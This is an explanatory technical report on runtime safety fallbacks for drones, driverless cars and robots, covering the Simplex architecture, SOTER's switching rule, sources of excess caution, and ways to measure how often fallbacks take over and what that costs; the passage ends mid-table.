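# Runtime safety fallbacks: how often they take over, what they cost, and whether operators disable them

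## What a runtime fallback is and why it can cost performance

A runtime fallback is a simple, trusted controller that takes over a machine when its usual, more capable controller may cause harm. Engineers build fallbacks into aircraft, drones, driverless cars and factory robots because the software that performs best is often too complex for anyone to prove safe, especially when it includes machine learning. A fallback limits the damage that a fault in that software can do. It also reduces performance, because a cautious fallback will sometimes take over when nothing was about to go wrong.

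In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) tested a drone that had to fly quickly between buildings. Its off-the-shelf controller prioritized speed, but the drone overshot in fast turns and some of its paths ran into obstacles. The team added a slower controller, built by a method that guarantees the drone will avoid obstacles. They also added a program that checks, at short intervals, where the drone could end up in the next moments under any command. If any of those positions is inside an obstacle, the slow controller takes over, steers the drone back into open space and then returns control. The drone completed a short course in 10 seconds on average with the fast controller alone (which could crash), 24 seconds with the slow one alone, and 14 seconds with both.

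### The Simplex architecture

The drone follows the Simplex architecture, a pattern that Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s. The main controller, which many papers call the advanced controller, normally runs the machine and is capable but unverified. The fallback controller is simpler and trusted. It counts as a verified fallback if someone has proved mathematically that it keeps the machine safe under stated assumptions. A monitor selects which of the two is in control. A takeover is any event in which the fallback replaces or overrides the main controller.

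The monitor must switch to the fallback controller while the machine is still in the recoverable set, meaning the states from which the fallback can keep it safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it has broken no rule yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so its recoverable set is every combination of speed and distance that leaves at least that much room. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and 50 metres if the fallback brakes at only 4.

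So the recoverable set depends on the fallback as well as the machine. The main controller may have better ways to avoid a collision, such as steering round the wall, but they don't count because nobody has proved that it will use them. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, define the recoverable set as one that the system never leaves if the fallback takes over anywhere inside it. They design their fallback to move towards safer states as quickly as possible, because a quicker fallback needs less margin and leaves the main controller in charge more of the time.

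Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, address how to upgrade a plant's software without stopping the plant. They describe a factory whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to change the control code had brought the whole process down. The standard defence at the time was to run copies of the software on several computers and follow the majority, which led to what they call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the majority outvotes the improvement. If they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. In *Evolving dependable real-time systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi trace part of the difficulty to commercial off-the-shelf parts, which keep systems affordable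 but bring in vendor-driven upgrades, some with bugs.

Simplex avoids the paradox by letting the two controllers give different commands, as long as both meet the safety requirements. The new controller can then run the plant on trial while the trusted one stands by. In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues invited audiences to put bugs into the controller of a balancing pendulum while it was running, and reported that the control could get better but not worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to a deposition process used in making semiconductors.

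Later work turned the upgrade method into a general principle. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with sorting a list. A fast, unverified program sorts first, and a checker confirms that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, proven program sorts the list instead. Physical machines are harder to check because often nobody can tell whether a single steering command is correct. The monitor can instead check whether the machine would still be recoverable after carrying out the command. If it would, the monitor allows the main controller's command without knowing whether it is correct.

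### Four kinds of safeguard

Simplex switches from one controller to another, while a safety filter keeps the main controller in place and changes its command only as much as safety requires. If a car is closing on a wall, a filter might reduce the throttle where a switch would brake hard. According to Hobbs and colleagues, filters take more computing but avoid chatter, the rapid flipping between two commands that wears out machinery and jolts passengers. However, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering among the drawbacks of safety filters and favors switching for machines with little computing power.

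Many machines have neither and rely instead on an engineered stop, a halting routine supported by testing and judgement but not a full proof. A driverless vehicle that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state. An industrial robot makes a protective stop when a person comes too close or it exceeds a limit. Engineers often choose this route because they cannot write equations that cover every danger. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes this difficulty with a small autonomous rover, which was guarded with limits on speed and on distance to obstacles. Stopping also requires that standing still is safe, which it isn't for a fixed-wing aircraft, so the equivalent there is to circle in a clear patch of sky.

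The remaining option is to pause and ask a human. Some fallbacks keep control until an operator has reviewed the problem and handed control back. Driverless fleets have remote assistance staff, who respond to a vehicle's requests for help without driving it.

| Safeguard | Who or what takes over | What the proof covers | What a takeover costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified fallback | A simpler controller | The machine stays within its safety limits, under stated assumptions | Slower or less useful work until the main controller returns |
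| Safety filter | No one; the filter alters the command | The same, if the filter has a proof and its model of the machine is accurate | A small departure from the intended action |
| Engineered stop | A halting routine | At most some parts of the routine | All of the machine's output until it restarts |
| Pause to ask a human | An operator or remote assistant | Nothing about the person's answer | Waiting time and the person's attention |

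One machine can have several fallbacks. A driverless car may stop by itself and then wait for a remote assistant, in which case a single event causes the performance losses of both.

### The performance tax

The performance tax is the speed, output or service that a machine loses because a fallback is present, compared with running the main controller alone. For the drone, it was 4 seconds on a 10-second course. But that comparison ignores the risk that the main controller, running alone, could hit a building. If no one would allow such a flight, the realistic alternative is to run the slow controller alone, and switching between the two controllers is 10 seconds faster than that. Anyone quoting a performance tax should say which alternative was actually available.

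Some of the performance loss occurs at each takeover. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in a driving simulator in *Synergistic Simplex*. Their main controller was a machine-learning system that drives the car. The safeguard was an earlier design that used a verified obstacle detector and could respond only by braking to a full stop. They placed a harmless obstacle in the neighbouring lane and kept the main controller from detecting it. Without the safeguard, the car finished all ten runs, in 10.5 seconds on average. With it, the car finished only one run in ten, in 15.3 seconds. The detector had no information about lanes, so it treated the obstacle as a danger, and the safeguard took over in situations that the main controller would have handled safely.

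Counting all nine runs as lost somewhat overstates the harm, because the simulation ended whenever the car came to a full stop, while a real car could have driven on. When the researchers moved the obstacle into the car's own lane, the unprotected car hit it in all ten runs and the protected car in none.

Another part of the performance loss comes from the safety margin that the machine keeps even when no takeover happens. The detector in that experiment is guaranteed to see an obstacle at distance x only if the obstacle is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the detection method. This determines how far away the detector is guaranteed to see the smallest obstacle that matters. The car must be able to stop within that distance, which sets a provably safe top speed, even on an empty road. The unprotected car was quickest partly because it exceeded that speed, so the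 gap between 10.5 and 15.3 seconds reflects both the margin and the takeovers.

Aircraft also give up performance for safety margin. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Sha observes that the main controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope in which the secondary controller is stable. On every flight, the aircraft therefore forgoes anything the main controller could do outside that envelope, even if the secondary controller never acts.

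Margins also grow because engineers can rarely calculate the recoverable set exactly and instead use a smaller region that they can prove lies inside it. A fixed ellipsoid takes little computation to check at runtime, but it is conservative for systems with nonlinear dynamics, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* notes. A longer look-ahead can also widen the margin. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) flew a simulated drone inside four walls and had the monitor check either one or two waypoints ahead. With the longer look-ahead, the drone kept further from the walls and so gave up space it might have needed for its task.

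Safeguards also cost money to build and staff, an expense that is easy to overlook because performance measures such as lap times don't include it. Nesti and colleagues point out that engineers must design a new switching rule for each system. According to Sha, engineers who build a verified fallback must also show that faults in the main controller cannot corrupt the fallback, that it runs on time, and that it works correctly despite those faults. This proof does not depend on the main controller, so engineers don't have to repeat it whenever that controller changes. That saves far more work for a company that updates its driving software every month than for one that ships a fixed product. Remote assistance offers no such saving, since staff have to be on duty whether or not a vehicle needs help.

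Reducing one of a fallback's drawbacks can make another worse. A faster-acting fallback costs more to design but allows a smaller safety margin. A very low speed limit may nearly eliminate takeovers but reduce the machine's output all day, so a low takeover count does not by itself show that a safeguard has little effect on performance.

### Loosening and disabling

An operator who finds the performance loss too great can loosen the safeguard, by moving its threshold so that it acts later or less often, or disable it, by switching it off or making it ineffective. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter, which rolls the wings level and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, allows both. Hobbs and colleagues describe a normal mode, a second mode for low-level flying with smaller buffers and less protection, and an off switch.

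Loosening a safeguard is not always a mistake. In 1995, Sha and colleagues planned for a new component to start under detailed checks that might slow the system, which engineers could reduce as the risk fell. The effect of loosening depends on how much of the margin is needed for safety. Suppose the car that needs 40 metres to stop has a monitor set to brake at 50. Lowering the threshold to 42 removes mostly unneeded margin, provided the stopping distance is accurate and the monitor checks often enough. Lowering it to 35 removes the guarantee that the car will stop in time, although the safeguard still brakes and appears to work. At 5 metres the safeguard is ineffective, and the operator has disabled it without switching it off.

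### Where the proofs are

Safety proofs are common in research systems but rare in commercial fleets. Even in research, they usually cover the fallback and the monitor but not the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends verified safety envelopes because complete verification of realistic learning-based systems is still infeasible. Commercial driverless cars and factory robots rely mainly on engineered stops and human help. Their records show how much these safeguards reduce performance in daily service, but not how much a verified fallback would reduce it in the same job. The drone experiments include proofs but were not run in commercial service, so they don't show the effect on daily operations.

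A proof also holds only if its assumptions do. Bansal and colleagues assumed static obstacles and working sensors. Desai and colleagues assumed no wind and static obstacles that the drone knows in advance. Their drone still crashed 34 times in 104 hours of simulated flight. Each time, the monitor had ordered the switch to the fallback controller, but the computer ran it too late for the drone to recover. The researchers expect that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent such crashes.

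## Setting the rule for when the fallback takes over

A monitor has to switch early enough for the fallback controller to prevent an accident, but switching too early causes unneeded takeovers. Desai and colleagues worked out a rule for when to switch in SOTER, the programming framework used for the drone that flew between buildings. They proved that a machine following the rule stays safe if certain assumptions hold.

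### SOTER's switching rule

The monitor runs once every Δ seconds. Each time, it reads the machine's state and applies one of two tests:

- If the main controller is in charge, the monitor calculates every state that the machine could reach in the next 2Δ seconds under any commands at all. If even one of those states lies outside the safe set, the fallback takes over.
- If the fallback is in charge, the monitor checks whether the machine has reached a smaller region inside the safe set, which Desai and colleagues call "safer". If it has, the main controller gets control back.

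Engineers must choose a safe set that the machine never leaves while the fallback is in charge, so the safe set lies inside the recoverable set. They must also choose the safer set so that a machine starting anywhere in it stays in the safe set for 2Δ, whatever the main controller does.

The look-ahead is 2Δ because two delays can add up. A danger that arises just after one check goes unnoticed until the next, up to Δ later. The fallback also runs at intervals of up to Δ, so another Δ may pass before it issues its first command.

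The rule also works for quantities other than position. Desai and colleagues used it to keep the drone's battery from running out in the air. The safe set is any charge above zero, and the fallback is a planner that lands the drone. The monitor subtracts the most charge that any commands could use in 2Δ from the present charge, and switches to the planner if the remainder might not be enough to land. It returns control only when the charge is above 85%. Because a battery drains slowly compared with how fast a drone moves, the team gave this monitor a longer Δ than the collision monitor.

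### Why the machine stays safe

Desai and colleagues prove that if one of two conditions holds at the start, one of them will hold at every later check. Either the fallback is in charge and the machine is in the safe set, or the main controller is in charge and no command could take the machine out of the safe set within the next Δ.

If the fallback is in charge and keeps control, the machine stays in the safe set, because engineers chose the set so that the fallback can keep the machine inside it. If the fallback hands control back, the machine is in the safer set and has at least 2Δ before it could leave the safe set. The next check comes within Δ, so at least Δ remains at every moment until then. The same reasoning applies when the main controller passes its test and keeps control. If the main controller fails its test, the machine still has about Δ left, because the statement was true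 just before the check. The fallback runs at least once in that time and takes control before the machine can leave the safe set.

The argument does not depend on how the main controller chooses its commands, but it does need the following:

- The monitor and both controllers run on time, at least once every Δ.
- The fallback really does keep the machine in the safe set indefinitely.
- Every command from the main controller falls within the range that the engineers allowed for.
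- The sensors report the machine's state accurately, within known bounds.
- The calculation of reachable states covers everything the machine can physically do.
- The machine starts in the safe set. SOTER begins with the fallback in charge.

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues point out in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* that the original Simplex papers and many recent ones assume the fallback has already been verified. Verifying it is usually the hardest step, since the proof has to cover unlimited time. Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor that instead simulates the fallback from the machine's current state during operation and stores the latest path that proved safe. This removes the need for a general proof in advance, but the monitor can simulate only a limited time ahead. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) note in *Comparing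 Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* that checking more points along the path extends the guarantee further into the future but takes more computing time.

The theorem also puts no limit on takeovers, so a fallback that never gave control back would satisfy it. Desai and colleagues therefore add a separate condition, that the fallback eventually brings the machine into the safer set from anywhere in the safe set. A fallback that can only brake may not meet this condition. If a vehicle stops a few centimetres from a wall, it is safe, but the monitor cannot return control because the main controller might accelerate. Someone then has to move the vehicle, unless engineers design the fallback to reverse as well.

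### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a vehicle drives straight towards a wall at 5 m/s. It can accelerate at 3 m/s² and brake at 4 m/s². If it brakes now, it needs v²/2b, or 3.1 metres, to stop, where v is its speed and b its braking rate.

The monitor has to act earlier than that, because the vehicle may speed up before the brakes come on. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, derived the distance it needs and checked the proof with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each logical step. If A is the greatest acceleration and ε is the longest time before the vehicle can react, the distance to the wall must be more than:

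d = v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(½Aε² + εv)

Under SOTER's rule, ε is 2Δ. The formula then splits into three parts:

| Term | What it covers | Δ = 0.1 s | Δ = 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| v²/2b | Braking from the present speed | 3.1 m | 3.1 m |
| ½Aε² + εv | Distance travelled at full acceleration before the fallback acts | 1.1 m | 6.5 m |
| (A/b)(½Aε² + εv) | Extra braking distance, because the vehicle is now faster | 0.8 m | 4.9 m |
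| Total | Distance at which the fallback takes over | 5.0 m | 14.5 m |

With the slower monitor, 11.4 of the 14.5 metres come from the one-second delay, during which the vehicle could accelerate from 5 to 8 m/s. If there are 5 metres of clear floor ahead, the faster monitor leaves the main controller in charge at up to 5 m/s, while the slower one takes over above about 1.2 m/s.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for safe driving distances, applies the same reasoning to automated cars. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), the following car may do anything during its response time, so the worst case is that it accelerates as hard as possible. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a formal proof of the resulting distance, which also assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can.

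### Where the excess caution comes from

The proof requires some caution, which engineers cannot remove without losing or weakening the guarantee. The rest comes from crude calculation or design choices, and engineers can reduce it. In the next table, Δ is 0.1 seconds, and each row except the last changes one thing about the example.

| Change to the example | Fallback takes over at |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 m |
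| The monitor sees each command before it takes effect, and the command is to hold speed | 3.6 m |
| The obstacle may approach at up to 1.5 m/s | 7.4 m |
| A slippery floor may halve the braking | 8.9 m |
| The position reading may be wrong by 0.3 m | 5.3 m |
| The speed reading may be wrong by 0.5 m/s | 5.8 m |
| The fallback brakes at only 3 m/s² | 6.3 m |
| Moving obstacle, slippery floor and both sensor errors together | 15.6 m |

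#### Allowing for any command

SOTER's rule covers every command the main controller could give, including full acceleration towards a wall. A competent controller will almost never do that, so many of the resulting takeovers are unnecessary.

In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues check the command the main controller has actually given. Their monitor calculates where that command will take the machine by the next check, and allows it if the machine stays safe on the way and is still recoverable when it arrives. This works only if the command cannot change between checks and the fallback can take over at the next check without delay. If both conditions hold and the time between checks, Δ, is 0.1 seconds, a vehicle keeping a steady 5 m/s can come within 3.6 metres of the wall before the fallback takes over. When Δ is 0.5 seconds,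 it can come within 5.6 metres, while under SOTER's rule the fallback would take over at 14.5 metres.

Engineers can therefore avoid most of this caution if the monitor can read commands before the machine carries them out. They still don't have to prove anything about the main controller. Desai and colleagues mention also modelling the main controller's behaviour, which would make the monitor more precise, but engineers would have to revise the model whenever the controller changed.

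#### Over-approximated reachable sets

Monitors can rarely calculate exactly where a machine might go, so they use a simpler shape that is certain to contain every position the machine could reach, along with some it couldn't. Mitsch and colleagues give the example of a robot driving at 4 m/s round a circle with a circumference of 2 metres. In one second it completes two laps but never gets more than 0.64 metres from where it started. A monitor that uses a box based on the distance travelled requires obstacles to be at least 4 metres away.

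The error grows with the length of the prediction. The monitor encloses the machine's possible states in a simple shape, calculates where everything in that shape could go, and encloses the result again. Each step carries forward the empty space from the one before, which engineers call the wrapping effect. The effect does little harm over one check interval, but it matters much more when engineers calculate the recoverable set, because that calculation has no time limit. Yang and colleagues note that it may never converge, or may converge on a set that leaves out many states from which the fallback could recover. Maderbacher and colleagues call these states the unknown recoverable region. The monitor has to treat them as dangerous because nobody has proved that the fallback can recover from them.

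Yang and colleagues avoided the open-ended calculation by using a barrier certificate, a mathematical function that separates the machine's possible paths from the unsafe states. They modelled a car that had to stop at a sign at position 11.3. But their software could find a certificate only after they moved the sign 1.3 units closer to the car, a margin that the car's brakes did not require.

A perfect calculation is usually impossible, so the proof requires some of this caution. Better shapes and more computing can remove much of it, up to a point. If a more precise check takes so long that Δ has to rise from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, the vehicle in the example loses 9.5 metres, probably more than the extra precision saves.

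#### Worst-case disturbances

A guarantee has to hold in the worst conditions that engineers say it covers. In the example, allowing for a floor that might halve the braking adds almost 4 metres, even when the floor is dry. Mitsch and colleagues assume the worst sequence, in which the robot accelerates on good ground and then reaches a slippery patch just as it needs to brake.

The proof requires a following distance that is safe in the worst case, but engineers decide how bad that case is. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* excludes the possibility that a comet hits the car in front and stops it dead. Excluding more common events, such as black ice, would also shorten the distance, but the guarantee would then not apply on icy roads.

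Engineers can reduce the distance a robot must keep from some obstacles by setting a separate maximum speed for each type of obstacle. Mitsch and colleagues observe that a robot that assumes one maximum speed for all obstacles must treat a wall as if it could move like a pedestrian. In the example, this adds 2.4 metres to the distance the robot must keep from the wall. A robot that can tell the two apart keeps the larger distance only from pedestrians.

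#### Sensor uncertainty

The monitor must use the shortest distance to the wall and the highest speed consistent with the sensor readings. A position error adds only its own length to the distance needed for a safe stop, but a speed error adds more because braking distance depends on the square of speed.

These allowances also compound. Weaker brakes mean a longer stop, which gives a moving obstacle more time to approach, and a speed error makes both worse. The four separate increases in the table add up to 12.4 metres, but the vehicle needs 15.6 metres when all four occur together.

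The proof requires this caution for a given sensor, though a better sensor would reduce it. Engineers could also reduce it by planning for an error that the sensor almost never exceeds, rather than the largest possible error. Mitsch and colleagues point out that the guarantee would then be a probability of staying safe.

#### A weak fallback

A gentle fallback can recover from fewer situations, so it has to take over earlier. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) review three kinds of safety filter that rely on a known escape manoeuvre in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. They conclude that a poor manoeuvre can hide the benefit of a better switching rule.

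Braking power affects a robot's safe speed more than many other features do. Mitsch and colleagues calculated how fast a small robot could safely drive through a doorway. Doubling its braking from 1 to 2 m/s² raised the limit from 0.61 to 0.85 m/s. Doubling its acceleration instead lowered the limit slightly, to 0.56 m/s, because the robot could gain more speed before it reacted.

Engineers can avoid this caution by building a stronger fallback, but passengers may prefer gentler braking to sudden stops, especially if many takeovers are unneeded. The RSS response to a car ahead, for example, is the hardest braking that is still comfortable, which requires a longer gap than an emergency stop would.

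#### Testing the fallback's path

Most monitors check only whether the fallback could still take over a moment later, not whether the main controller's own path is safe. Kim and colleagues call this "safety evaluation on backup" and demonstrate it in a simulation of motorway driving. The car is in a clear lane, and its fallback is to move to an empty lane further over, but another vehicle is travelling in the lane between. Staying in its lane is safe, but two of the three filters triggered the lane change because they based safety on whether that manoeuvre would still be possible. On average over five trials, these two left the main controller's commands unchanged only 67.5% and 60.8% of the time. The third filter also considered handing over later, and it never intervened.

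In a second simulation, a robot had to travel along a corridor that a large obstacle repeatedly swept through. The fallback was to move into a recess in the wall. The same two filters sent the robot back to the recess whenever the obstacle approached, and the robot never reached its goal.

The monitor can avoid this caution if it can predict what the main controller will do for several seconds. The third filter looked up to 6 seconds ahead on the motorway and 10 in the corridor. It still required a safe handover at the end of the predicted path, so the guarantee held. But it relied on an accurate model of the other traffic over that whole period. If engineers cannot predict the main controller or its surroundings that far ahead, the fallback has to take over early to keep the guarantee.

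### Switching too late or too often

If engineers remove caution in the wrong place, the monitor switches too late. In the example with Δ at 0.1 seconds, suppose the vehicle is just far enough from the wall to pass one check and then accelerates as hard as it can. If the fallback brakes 0.2 seconds later, the last moment the rule allows, the vehicle stops right at the wall. If the computer runs the fallback 0.1 seconds after that, the vehicle hits the wall at 2.8 m/s. The same kind of delay caused the crashes in Desai and colleagues' simulated flights.

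The monitor's own calculation can also be late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* reports that the monitor on its robot took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, almost 150 times as long. Engineers have to set Δ by the worst case because one missed check breaks the proof.

An optimistic model causes the same error without any delay. If the model uses a braking rate of 4 m/s² and the floor allows only 2 m/s², the vehicle will reach the wall at about 2.3 m/s even if the fallback starts on time, at 5.0 metres. A monitor that waits for the machine to break a limit is usually late as well. Dunlap and colleagues' spacecraft has a speed limit that falls as it nears the docking target. Waiting until it exceeds the limit works only if its thrusters can always slow it at least as fast as the limit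 falls.

A monitor can also switch to the fallback at the right moment but return control too soon. For their drone, Desai and colleagues made the safer set as large as the proof allows, which keeps the main controller in charge for longer. If the vehicle in the example also used the largest safer set allowed, the fallback would take over at 5.0 metres and brake for one interval, leaving the vehicle doing 4.6 m/s with 4.5 metres left. The switching distance at that speed is 4.4 metres, so the main controller would get control back after a tenth of a second. If it accelerated again, the next check would trigger another takeover. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a short Δ and a large safer set make this switching back and forth more likely.

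SOTER's proof rules out collisions however often control switches, but it does not prevent chatter. In systems without such a proof, switching can itself be dangerous. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) warns that rapid switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even when each controller is stable alone. The usual remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period for which one controller must stay in charge. *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes a trade-off between a short dwell time, which permits too much switching, and a long one, which makes the system slow to respond.

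A safety fallback should apply that delay only when handing control back, because any delay in taking over uses up the 2Δ that the proof relies on. In *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023), a learned controller regains control only after the risk has stayed acceptable for a set number of seconds. The proof still holds, but the learned controller works in a smaller set of situations. In the wall example, holding the fallback for one second would leave the vehicle 2.0 metres from the wall, moving at 1 m/s. It would then need only 0.6 metres, so another immediate takeover would be unlikely, but it would have lost four-fifths of its speed.

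Dunlap and colleagues recommend using both unlatched and latched safeguards on the same spacecraft. An unlatched safeguard handles routine corrections and can return control as soon as the danger passes. A latched safeguard keeps control until a specified condition is met, and can be used while an operator investigates a fault. Longer holds reduce the number of takeovers, but each one disrupts normal operation more.

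## Measuring takeovers and their cost

The number of takeovers is not enough to judge a fallback, because longer holds can reduce that number while making the machine lose more time. Each of the main measures is incomplete.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover rate | Takeovers per hour or per kilometre | How long each takeover lasts and what it costs |
| Time share | Time under the fallback, divided by operating time | Slower running between takeovers, and costs to other people |
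| Task time | Time to finish a job, compared with each controller alone | Jobs that the machine never finishes |
| Unneeded share | Unneeded takeovers, divided by all takeovers | Hazards that the monitor missed |
| Harm averted | Accidents expected without the fallback, minus accidents with it | The cost of the unneeded takeovers |

Desai and colleagues reported several of these measures for their drone. In 104 hours of simulated flight between random points in a city, covering about 1,505 kilometres, the fallback took over 109 times, or roughly once an hour and once every 14 kilometres. The main controller was in charge more than 96% of the time. On the short course, which repeated the same few turns, adding the fallback made the drone 40% slower. The share of time the fallback is in control on one route is therefore a poor guide to the delay it causes on another.

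Time lost in seconds is also hard to compare between machines. One solution is to divide it by the difference between the two controllers' task times. On the short course, the drone lost 4 of the 14 seconds that separated its two controllers, or 29% of the main controller's advantage. An average task time should be reported with a completion rate because the average may cover only the few runs that finished, as in Bansal and colleagues' driving test.

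Safety filters need other measures because many of their corrections are small. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines an intervention rate, the share of states in which the filter overrides the proposed command. The rate covers only states that the machine visits with the filter running, so a filter that confines a robot to an empty corner, where it never gets near anything, could have a low rate.

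A filter can also take over often with little loss of performance. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026), a pilot shared control with an assistance system that developed faults. The filter was active 67–100% of the time in the fault scenarios, yet tracking error, the gap between intended and actual motion, stayed within 14% of what the pilot achieved alone. Without the filter, the faults raised tracking error by 8–77%. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a study of a filter for motor racing, averages the size of the filter's changes over all driving, including moments with no change, so the result reflects both how often the filter acts and how large its changes are.

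### When a short stop costs a lot

Suppose 500 driverless cars each operate for 10 hours a day, and the fallback stops one of them in a narrow street for 40 minutes. The fallback has been in control for 0.013% of the fleet's operating time that day. If the stop delays 300 drivers by five minutes each, they lose 25 hours in total, which the fleet's operating time does not include.

Some stops have far more serious effects. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, stopped Waymo robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, during disruptions that included a blackout in December 2025. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the city's transit agency now logs driverless-car incidents under a separate dispatch category and that some take up to an hour to resolve.

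Counting the most disruptive takeovers separately helps. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) does this for software that decides when to correct a deployed machine-learning model. Without an extra check on the evidence, the software intervened in 16–19% of the periods when the model was already safe, but it took the most disruptive steps, retraining the model or restoring an old version, in only 2–3%. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) scores a chemical plant's safety and continued production separately over 48 hours, so an orderly shutdown passes on safety but fails on production.

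### What the main controller would have done

A takeover was unneeded if the main controller would have handled the situation safely, but the takeover prevents anyone from observing what that controller would have done. If a drone brakes in front of a wall, its flight path looks the same whether the main controller was about to turn away or about to crash. Desai and colleagues describe their 109 takeovers as avoided failures, but their switching rule is so cautious that some were probably unneeded.

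Researchers also disagree about what "unneeded" means. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) aims for a filter that overrides a command only when a safe sequence of later commands is unlikely to exist. Suppose a vehicle needs 3 metres to stop, its main controller is about to drive into a wall, and the fallback takes over at 10 metres. The takeover was needed in the sense that the main controller would have crashed, but by the stricter test it came too early, because the vehicle could still have stopped safely later. The share of takeovers counted as unneeded can therefore differ greatly between the two definitions, even when the records are the same.

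#### Simulation replay

Engineers can load the moment before a takeover into a simulator and let the main controller continue. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues did this in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) for test cars that drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019. The fallback was a trained person at the wheel. For each takeover, the team ran the software version the car had been using and checked whether the car's simulated path overlapped with any other road user's recorded path.

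An overlap did not prove that a collision would have happened. If a car slows for a pedestrian and its operator overrides it to keep going, the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the car slows down and the recorded vehicle behind runs into it, although a real driver would probably have reacted. In such cases, Schwall and colleagues therefore replaced the recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve.

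Of the takeovers, 29 led to simulated contact and more than 99.9% did not. The total includes every time automated driving ended for any reason, and only a tiny fraction had to do with safety, so the 99.9% figure does not show how many safety takeovers were unneeded. The model also gives one response per situation, but real drivers' reaction times vary enough to change the outcome. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive".

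*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) suggests that replaying everyone else's movements unchanged is reasonable only for about a second after the car's behaviour changes, since drivers take roughly that long to react.

If the original run was also a simulation, engineers can restore its exact state and try several responses. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) ran 128,340 such trials with simulated robot arms. In one set of 66 failed runs, it tested both continuing and a scripted recovery from every saved moment. In 32 of those runs, neither response met the paper's standard for likely success at any saved moment. An alarm in one of those 32 runs could be correct and still not prevent the failure.

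#### Shadow running

In shadow running, the monitor records when it would take over but does not act, so engineers can see what the main controller does next. The method is safe only if something else, usually a human driver, can prevent an accident. It also doesn't show how the fallback would have performed.

Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, studied a version of silent testing in which a complete virtual car receives the real car's sensor data but cannot steer or brake the real car. Once the virtual car brakes and the real one doesn't, the sensor data no longer match the virtual car's position. Wang converted the data to that position and treated how long each virtual car runs as a key setting.

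#### Expert review

Reviewers can also judge each takeover from the recordings. The carmaker Li Auto combined this kind of review with shadow running before letting a new automatic emergency braking system control the brakes. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* that experts double-checked every trigger from the first 10 million kilometres and found more than 100 valid triggers for each false one.

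A trigger counts as valid if the experts thought it was justified, which doesn't show that a crash would have followed. People differ in how much risk they accept, so they disagree most about borderline cases, where it is hardest to determine what share of triggers were unneeded. While preparing training data, the team set aside about 70,000 of roughly a million labelled samples because an initial model could not fit their labels, which the team took as a sign of ambiguity.

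The fleet drove over a billion kilometres with braking switched on. Distance per accident was 35% higher than with the company's older, rule-only system, which means about 26% fewer accidents per kilometre. Wang and colleagues published only the relative improvement, so outsiders cannot calculate how many accidents the system prevented for each false braking.

### Why most takeovers can be unneeded

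Suppose 1 decision in 10,000 is hazardous, and a monitor catches 99% of hazards with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. In a million decisions there are 100 hazards, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 0.5% of the 999,900 safe decisions, or about 5,000 times. Only 99 of the roughly 5,100 takeovers, about 2%, are needed.

In general, if p is the share of decisions that are hazardous, d the share of hazards caught and f the false-alarm rate, then:

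share of takeovers needed = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

| False-alarm rate | Needed takeovers | Unneeded takeovers | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
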